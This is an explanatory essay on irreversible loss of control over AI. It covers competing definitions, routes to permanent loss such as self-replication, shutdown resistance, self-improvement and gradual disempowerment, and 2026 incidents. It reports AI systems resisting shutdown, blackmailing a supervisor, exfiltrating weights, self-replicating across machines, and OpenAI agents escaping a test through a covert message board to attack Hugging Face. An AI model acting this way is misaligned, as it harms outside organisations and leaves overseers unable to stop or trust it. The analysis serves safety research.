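# Irreversible loss of control over AI: thresholds, shutdown powers and fallback plans

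## What would it mean to lose control of AI for good?

Loss of control over AI means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. A more recent policy argument builds on it, holding that some losses of control might be irreversible, so governments should prevent them rather than count on repairing the damage afterwards. Opponents would treat AI like most other technologies, which engineers make safe by releasing them in steps, watching what fails and fixing it.

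Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as how capable AI systems will become, but a surprising amount comes from people using "control" and "irreversible" to mean different things.

### Models, weights and what it takes to stop them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer tunes through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most of that computing happens in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips with the electricity and cooling they need. One data centre can run many copies of a model at once, and copies of the weights can be stored in several countries.

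An AI agent is a model that a program has connected to tools. The program gives the model a task, and the model outputs an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out the action and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or somebody ends it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to act as the important difference from earlier generative AI. An agent may already have taken a bad action by the time anyone reads the log, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does nothing until a person relies on it.

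"Stopping" a model can mean ending its computation by killing the process or cutting power to the machines. The weights stay on disk, so anyone with access to them can start the model again. Stopping can also mean cutting off users by closing their accounts or switching off the service they use to reach the model, though the company may keep running it internally. Stopping a model permanently requires destroying every copy of its weights, which requires knowing where all the copies are.

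An incident in July 2026 shows why cutting off a model's customers is different from shutting the model down. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Cutting off every paying customer would not have stopped the models, because no customer was running them. OpenAI had to end the computation, which it could do only after someone noticed that the models had escaped.

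### What counts as losing control

A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, called the term "loss of control" "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, it already covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails.

The definition with the widest international backing is far stricter. It comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats everyday misbehaviour by current systems as a reliability problem. It concentrates on active loss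 of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and mostly leaves aside the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that their own control weakens. Casper and Mindermann include both kinds.

Casper and Mindermann also keep an older formula, "no clear path to regaining control", which the first *International AI Safety Report* used in 2025. That wording left it unclear whether a case counted as loss of control if recovery was feasible but extremely costly. Under the 2026 wording, it does. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases an emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

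Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* at Apollo Research, which studies how AI systems might deceive or escape their overseers. They found no agreed definition of loss of control in AI, and no suitable one in aviation, defence or nuclear power, so they examined the scenarios that other writers describe. They reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios that told a detailed causal story and fitted at least one of four existing definitions. Only 12 of these had enough detail to put a dollar figure on the outcome. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

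From these, Stix and colleagues derived three degrees of loss of control. A "Deviation" does some harm, but less than about $1.4 billion in damage, and is easy to contain. They adapted that figure from an American government threshold for national-level cyber events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as the main example. They classified eight scenarios as Bounded, four as Strict and none as Deviations, and therefore conclude that Deviations should not count as loss of control.

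The sample included only works that reflect on future AI progress and its threats, and people who write about such threats rarely discuss small accidents. The absence of small accidents from the sample is therefore weak evidence about what the term should cover.

A second problem bears more directly on irreversibility. Stix and colleagues define two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both, reasoning that the two are nearly equivalent for these scenarios. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal of their graph, which leaves no place for a terrible event that someone can stop in an hour or a modest one that nobody can stop. They are open about this, but we can learn much more from the review about how bad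 the imagined disasters are than about how reversible they are.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before discussing its loss. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count. A person or group in control must be able to set and revise goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and parts that do not work against one another. Damage to any of these weakens control.

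Control comes in degrees, and one always has to ask who has it and at what level. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts swamped by AI-generated fake evidence are less able to do their job, even though no AI has taken charge of them.

The complaint seems right, but the replacement definition is very broad. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have been possible for a long time. Their examples of AI working against its deployer's goals include an airline chatbot that granted discounts against company policy, which is not a case that needs emergency powers. Their account is most useful for pushing others to specify who has lost control, and of what.

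The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these definitions differ. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated cyberattack, which it had reported to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The breach was serious, but Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited. The table adds a definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

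| Definition | Was the July 2026 attack a loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, read literally | Yes | OpenAI was not reliably directing models that had left its test |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Recovery was possible, and nothing in the reported damage suggests extreme cost |
| Stix and colleagues | No, a Deviation | The reported harm was nowhere near $1.4 billion |
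| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for some | OpenAI lost control of its test and Hugging Face of some of its systems; humanity at large did not lose control |

Stix and colleagues found the same split in a smaller case, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident counts as loss of control under the literal EU wording but not under the international one, although they doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include such cases.

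So when Booth writes that observers see the July attack as the first real-world loss of control, and someone else replies that no loss of control has ever happened, both can be right under different definitions. The plainer definition, that the people responsible cannot promptly correct or stop the system, is still preferable for a good reason. If a loss of control must by definition be almost impossible to recover from, every case that people do recover from is excluded, and nobody can ask how often recovery works.

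### Four meanings of "irreversible"

In ordinary policy use, an event is irreversible if nobody has a way to undo it, or if every available way would take too long or cause unacceptable harm or expense.

Human extinction would be physically impossible to undo, since nobody would be left to reverse it. Gruetzemacher notes that recovery could also be impossible if humanity survived but AI systems had permanently marginalised people. Experts disagree sharply about whether these outcomes are realistic. According to Bengio and colleagues, some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

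Other outcomes could be undone, but only with too much money and effort. Take an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. To recall it, somebody would have to find every copy on every private computer, including those in countries whose governments refuse to help, and a single missed file would be enough for the model to spread again. Casper and Mindermann describe the risks of such models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release, with safeguards that users can remove fairly easily, and put the models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. The release is irreversible whether or not harm follows, and plenty of released models do more good than harm. How much money and effort is too much also depends on the stakes. A government would do far more to recall a model that helps people build a pandemic virus than one that writes poor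 essays.

Some changes would be irreversible only because people had too little time to undo them. Suppose an agent could copy itself to a new machine every ten minutes, and each copy did the same. After two and a half hours there would be 32,768 of them. OpenAI took that long in September 2026 to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). OpenAI had already upgraded its security after the Hugging Face attack, but the upgrades weren't enough, and the company paused training for a second time, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

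The copying in this example is hypothetical. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. By July, Casper and Mindermann were pointing to agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, though they too considered current abilities insufficient for a full loss of control. The example still shows that the limit is one of time, since any one copy is easy to delete and a team that could respond in twenty minutes would face four copies. Preparation can move this limit, but it cannot make extinction reversible. If the response is delayed until there are too many copies to hunt down, the main obstacle can become the resources required rather than the time available.

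Finally, people may fully regain control but still suffer permanent harm. Suppose an agent running a hospital's systems goes wrong and patients die. Staff may shut it down within the hour and restore everything from backups, but they can't undo the deaths. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up, and their measure of persistence covers only stopping the harm. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) later gave a looser definition, in which humans no longer control an AI system "and its impacts". Under that definition, switching the system off need not end the loss of control.

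### When should prevention come before correction?

Which of these meanings has to hold before a government should put preventing a loss of control ahead of getting better at correcting one?

Permanent harm alone cannot justify putting prevention ahead of learning from accidents. Cars and ladders kill people every year, and societies still make them safer largely by studying accidents. If any death justified prevention first, almost nothing would go on sale, so the case for it has to depend largely on the scale of the harm. A loss of control that is physically impossible to reverse is plainly enough, because no means of correction would remain. But physical impossibility is a poor requirement for taking action, because experts disagree about whether such outcomes are possible, and a government that waited for a demonstration would act only after the catastrophe had happened.

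Most of the real dispute therefore concerns how difficult recovery would be and how much time there would be for it. Both depend partly on what people do beforehand. Faster shutdown makes more failures correctable, while publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect. Prevention also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Governments have to decide when the recovery they foresee is too difficult, or the warning too short, to keep relying on repair.

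## How could a loss of control become permanent?

People fix most failures once they notice them, so anyone who expects a permanent loss of control has to explain what would stop people from fixing it. Writers on the subject have offered five main explanations. An AI system might copy itself to computers that its developer does not control. It might hide its behaviour and resist correction until people can no longer act. AI might improve itself faster than people can respond. A system might gather so much money, support and infrastructure that people would have to defeat it as an opponent to stop it. Or society might grow so dependent on AI that nobody could switch it off, even if no system had resisted control. One scenario can combine several of these, but each depends on a different assumption.

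### Copying beyond reach

A system with access to its own weights and to other machines could install itself elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this could be permanent. Switching off the developer's servers would not stop copies already running around the world. If the copies also changed as they spread, those best at avoiding detection and earning money would last longest. The surviving population would then get harder to remove, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

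*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes controlled tests in which models copied themselves. The argument that self-replication could make a loss of control permanent depends more on whether the copies could find enough hardware, keep paying for it, and keep running on it while people searched for them.

That could be hard for a large model. The same paper notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. Most AI runs on chips called GPUs. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's GPU clusters and China has about 15%, so two governments have jurisdiction over about 90% of it. The largest models have also needed linked chips that exchange data at high speed, which produces a detectable signature, according to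 *Beyond Training* (2026).

The signature is getting weaker, though. *Beyond Training* describes newer designs that use only part of a model for each query, which reduces the traffic between chips, and networks that split a single request across machines in different places. People already run compressed versions of open-weight models on consumer hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that as the facility needed for a given capability shrinks, governments could still police the facilities they knew about, but finding hidden ones would become intractable.

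So the objection is strongest for the largest models and weakens over time. However, the copies easiest to hide would probably be small ones, which can do the least damage. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, but he accepts in *The Closing Window* that some self-copying systems might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. A stray copy that nobody can find may be a permanent nuisance, like an old computer virus, without people having lost control of anything important.

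### Hiding and resisting

Escaped copies are a bigger problem if the system has a reason to avoid correction. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-directed systems would have one. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) restates the argument using chess. A system whose goal is to play good chess can't play while switched off, so it should try to stay on. By the same reasoning, it should acquire resources, copy itself and keep its goal unchanged. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

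Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) made the argument more general. Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent system would share human goals. He also claims that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as survival, because these help with a wide range of final goals. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to continue existing even if it places no value on survival itself. A system has a "goal" in this sense if it consistently chooses actions that bring about some result, whether or not it has feelings.

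Bostrom adds that a software agent that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. It would have more reason to ensure that future copies keep the same goals. Such an agent might allow one machine to be shut down but resist retraining, which is how developers usually correct a model.

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous could come too late for people to act on it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers the plan of measuring whether a system has become dangerously capable and shutting it down if it has. By the time the danger is apparent, the system may already be able to prevent the shutdown. An agent that expected correction would also have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it, so people could learn little from its good behaviour during that time.

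How strong is the reason to resist? Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that helps here. Suppose someone will press a shutdown button with probability *g*, and the agent can interfere to reduce this to a lower probability *f*. Let *U* be how much the agent values what happens if the button stays unpressed, and *P* how much it values what happens if someone presses it. In the simplest case, where the agent maximises expected value, leaving the button alone is worth *gP* + (1 − *g*)*U*, and interfering is worth *fP* + (1 − *f*)*U*. The gain from interfering is the difference:

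(*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*)

This is positive whenever the agent prefers to stay on, so the agent interferes. Thornley proves a similar result from weaker assumptions, but one of them is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button. If we drop that assumption and subtract a penalty *c* for tampering, the agent interferes only if (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*) is greater than *c*. With *g* at 0.9, *f* at 0.1 and *U* − *P* at 10, the gain from interfering is 8, so a penalty of 9 is enough to stop it. Much of the philosophical dispute is about how large *c* would be, and whether training could make it reliably large.

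The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from what is useful to have to what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't going to try to become one, because trying would take time and likely fail. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines an agent with randomly drawn desires and works out what it would choose if it were perfectly rational. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving current desires and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival as such, which weakens Omohundro's argument. But the bias towards preserving desires is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct a system by retraining it.

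*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that we don't need to draw goals at random. If a system must keep running for some time to achieve a goal, shutting it down sooner must set the goal back. This is true almost by definition, but it shows only that *U* is greater than *P*, not how *c* compares with the gain.

The reply therefore does little against Thorstad, whose objection I find the more serious of the two for this argument... 

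Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, could conflict with staying on. The argument that agents would resist shutdown also has to cover the cases that matter most, in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have, so predicting resistance in those cases requires further assumptions about what the agent values and how much. Some models have evaded shutdown in tests, but he notes that the leading experiment involved maths problems, with nothing serious at stake.

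Conitzer proposes designing AI systems around Omohundro's exception. Developers would make shutdown a system's main goal, and either give it useful work as a second goal or promise to shut it down once it had done the work. A system powerful enough to escape its limits would then use that power to switch itself off. However, a system with this goal might cause trouble to get people to shut it down.

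### Improving faster than people can respond

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) said that AI might soon automate much of AI research. If each successor were also better at AI research, it could develop the next one faster.

Suppose an AI's first successor takes 12 months to build, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and people need three months to test each of them. The testers finish testing the second successor just as the third arrives, after 21 months. The fourth arrives six weeks later, when they are only halfway through testing the third, and they never catch up. If easy improvements run out instead, so that each successor takes slightly longer than the last, the testers always keep up. The argument that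 development will outrun testing therefore depends on each round of improvement speeding up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

Physical limits are one reason to doubt this. Faster researchers do not automatically get more chips or quicker experiments, and Barnett notes that new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But better software can reduce the number of chips required. He cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years, a training run that now needs 100,000 GPUs would need about 3,700 at the slow rate and less than one at the fast rate. That range is too wide to support many confident forecasts, but even the slow rate would be a problem for rules that apply only to very large clusters.

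In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises a model of self-improvement in which limited resources are the only outside disruption. He argues that technology in reality develops within a society that can resist it. This is a good objection if self-improvement takes decades in public view, but a weaker one if it takes months inside one company, because outsiders cannot respond to something they do not know about.

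Self-improvement alone also isn't a loss of control, because a more capable successor could still accept correction. This argument therefore depends on the previous one.

### Becoming an opponent

An agent that earned or stole money could rent more computers and run more copies of itself. *Signals in the Noise* identifies a feedback loop that human criminals do not have, since more computing power makes the agent itself more capable. With enough resources, it could pay people to help it or own equipment that others rely on, which would make it much harder to stop than an ordinary program.

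Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual explanation of why an AI system would seize control conflates claims of very different strength. It is plausible that power helps with many goals, less obvious that many agents will therefore pursue it, and much less obvious that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world.

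Thorstad also doubts that training mistakes would produce goals extreme enough to close the gap. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that language models understand instructions better than Russell's example assumes, but weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it has tools and a difficult task. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a test.

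A system could also be very hard to stop without seeking total power. It would need only enough leverage that stopping it would do more harm than people were willing to accept, and people might give it that leverage themselves. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an advanced system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and access for a single malfunction to cause a grave loss of control. The system might expand its own access, or developers might grant it access because that was useful. The second possibility avoids most of Thorstad's objection, since it doesn't require the system to seek power. But granting access only makes a disaster possible, and people can still withdraw it before anything goes wrong.

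### Dependence without rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen even if every AI system does what its users ask. It starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

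If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less need to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so can more easily ignore them. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would also risk losing to rivals that did not. At first people might remain rich but have little influence over the economy's direction. In the extreme case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food, and could no longer change course through strikes, votes or revolts. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call the result "effectively irreversible".

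Kulveit and colleagues expect problems in one institution to spread to others. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, it makes up for lost wages, but people then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. They regard limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone might fall behind. They still think people can intervene now.

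Jedlička mainly objects that the feedback in this story only makes things worse. Societies argue, organise and fight over new technology, and he thinks a scenario without serious conflict is implausible. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that brings it down, and fear of losing control to AI could similarly provoke a backlash long before any control was lost.

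Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This could make resistance fail, but they don't show that it must. Jedlička is right that a gradual loss of control is unlikely to go unopposed. However, people have to oppose it while they still have some leverage, since a general strike achieves little once employers no longer need workers.

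Dependence alone is also not enough to make a loss of control permanent. The risk arises when people can neither do without a system nor change how it works. No modern country could switch off its electricity supply for a month without great suffering, but people can still regulate the grid, repair it and replace its power stations.

### Permanent, or only expensive?

Two of the five routes would be permanent in principle, because they end with people either dead or unable to regain influence. The other three make recovery harder, but the loss of control becomes permanent only if they lead to one of those outcomes.

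| Route | What would make it permanent | What happens otherwise | What it needs beyond the AI of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The copies are dangerous and can defeat every attempt to remove them | A long and expensive clean-up | Survival against a determined search |
| Hiding and resisting | People find out only after they have lost the means to act | A later, costlier correction | Concealment that holds up until the system cannot be stopped |
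| Self-improvement | A successor that resists and that no human response can stop | Tests and rules go out of date | Research that continues with little or no human input |
| Becoming an opponent | Humanity loses | A costly conflict | Far greater ability to plan, earn and defend itself |
| Dependence | Institutions no longer need people and can ignore or suppress them | A painful withdrawal | Replacement of people in nearly all work, though dependence can start much earlier |

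The last column could go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, said that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, reported in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Agents would still need more than this ability to keep running while governments tried to shut them down.

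Barnett rates the reversibility of 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. These ratings are his own judgements, and they concern the power to restrain AI rather than loss of control itself. The five that are almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or model weights, such as better algorithms, which the world can't unlearn, and the training or release of a dangerous model. The reversible ones include company lobbying and countries' refusal to accept inspections, which governments can later reconsider.

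Deleting a dangerous model might not restore the earlier situation either. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not currently prove it to a rival country.

Nobody knows how far any of these developments can go before recovery becomes impossible, and Barnett warns that people may discover that point only after passing it. He concludes that governments should act early. But the point could also be a long way off, so his argument is most persuasive for measures that would have few downsides if he is wrong, such as tracking where the chips are.

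## What do tests and incidents show about stopping AI systems?

Researchers can test parts of a permanent loss of control, though nobody can safely test the whole. Since 2025 they have checked whether models comply with a shutdown and can copy themselves to other machines. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems. Those incidents showed how long people take to notice such behaviour and what it takes to end it.

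### Do models comply with shutdown?

Palisade Research, a group that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, ran the best-known experiment in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

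The models had been told to solve the problems but not that shutdown came first, so it isn't very surprising that they kept working. Schlatter and colleagues therefore added a line telling the models to comply with shutdown, which cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interrupted their work, and to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

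Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the instructions were still ambiguous. When it told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to use the command, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. The second result is more revealing, because a system trying to preserve itself should resist more when it learns that it is about to be erased. The models' behavior looks much more like confusion about the task than like the survival drive that Omohundro predicted.

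Confusion can still matter in an emergency, because an operator may not have time to find the right wording. But Thorstad seems right that the experiment supports only modest conclusions. It used a single task, and after the first clarification nearly all the remaining trouble came from Grok 4. The set-up also gave the model access to the shutdown script, whereas a data centre operator can end a model's computation from outside without its cooperation. The experiment therefore tested whether models would help or hinder a shutdown, but not whether people could carry one out.

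In a second test from 2025, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 a set of fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

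That is welcome, although a developer that knows a test can train its models to pass it without fixing everything the test was meant to reveal. Anthropic's later simulations looked at less obvious failures, such as an agent altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. These would make it harder for people to realise that they should switch a system off, which turned out to be a bigger problem in 2026 than systems refusing to switch off.

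### Can models copy themselves?

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the separate abilities a model would need to replicate itself. Its RepliBench tests covered getting hold of resources, getting a model's weights out, running the model on new machines and keeping it there. Given ten tries at a task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the institute scored each ability separately, and a model that can do each step may still fail to complete them all in sequence.

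Palisade tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. An agent had to break into a second machine, copy a model onto it and get the copy running, with no human help after the first prompt. Many runs ended in a refusal. The paper's headline rates exclude these runs, but the last column of the table includes them.

| Agent | Model it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
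|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 33% | 27% |

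The improvement from 6% to 81% took nine months. However, the Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight model called Qwen rather than copying themselves, because their own weights are on their developers' servers, out of the agents' reach. The high figure for Opus 4.6 therefore shows that it can install another model on a poorly protected machine, which is much easier than escaping from Anthropic would be.

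The open-weight models copied themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine until the researchers stopped the run.

Copies multiply only if each one produces more than one successor, on average, before somebody deletes it. At a success rate of 19%, a copy needs about five tries for each success. The paper puts each replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so five tries would take roughly three to five hours if failures take as long as successes. It also cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time one copy could make dozens of others, and each of those could do the same.

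This calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets. Palisade's targets each had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the prompt told the agent where to find them. A real target also needs suitable GPUs, which few machines on the internet have. The paper suggests that finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

The agents were also instructed to replicate themselves. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as models' scores for the ability to replicate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Other researchers have elicited attempts by giving a model a motive. In one experiment, they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, it copied out what it took to be its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in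 the control condition.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes another test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down services that an agent has deployed. The results of such tests are ambiguous if the agent's job is to keep a service available, because making a copy may just be a way of doing that job. The maths experiment has a similar ambiguity.

As the previous section noted, escaped copies might evolve to become harder to remove. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can replicate and adapt under selection. But selection also favoured fewer mutations, and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its own mutation rate to zero. That may limit how far the copies could evolve, but it wouldn't stop them from replicating unchanged.

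### How did OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face?

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reported that several models had taken part, that one internal research model had caused most of the damage, and that the problems dated back to May.

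On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had not given these agents any way to communicate, but they gradually began using the server as a message board. On May 26, an agent used the same server to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who would later lead the security response did not understand that it was happening or why it mattered.

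By July 4 the agents were using the server so heavily that it crashed. Security staff opened an incident, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server by July 8. The rebuild wiped the message board, though the staff didn't realise its importance. The tests resumed, and that same day the agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board.

OpenAI noticed and fixed a failure, but the fix lasted less than a day, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on repairs. Staff had treated the problem as a faulty server, but the agents still had the same tasks, skills and tendency to break rules to finish their work.

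The tasks came from a hacking test called ExploitGym. It has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. By July 11 they were running commands on its servers. Many already had the right answer, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

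Some agents read the message board and declined to join in, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. One agent paused because it had no authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. An agent that behaves acceptably alone may therefore behave worse in a group, and companies that test agents one at a time could miss this.

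Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and stopped it on its own systems before disclosing it on July 16. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's networks. On July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster, and an alert about unusual use of credentials prompted OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI began ending the test runs that day and linked the agents' activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. By then, eight days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, and 54 since one of them first got online.

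OpenAI then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. The agents had already obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, and some running on GPT-5.6 Sol had copied private test material into a public dataset. Companies can replace stolen passwords, but they can't make data private again once others have seen it.

### What did Anthropic find in its own records?

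In July, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts. It searched about 141,000 and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Forkast reported that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them on July 27. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was a real company, but did not stop in any of them.

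That first search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for outside evaluators. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In its defence, Anthropic notes that each case involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned exercise, and that the models sometimes tried to stop. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked those systems.

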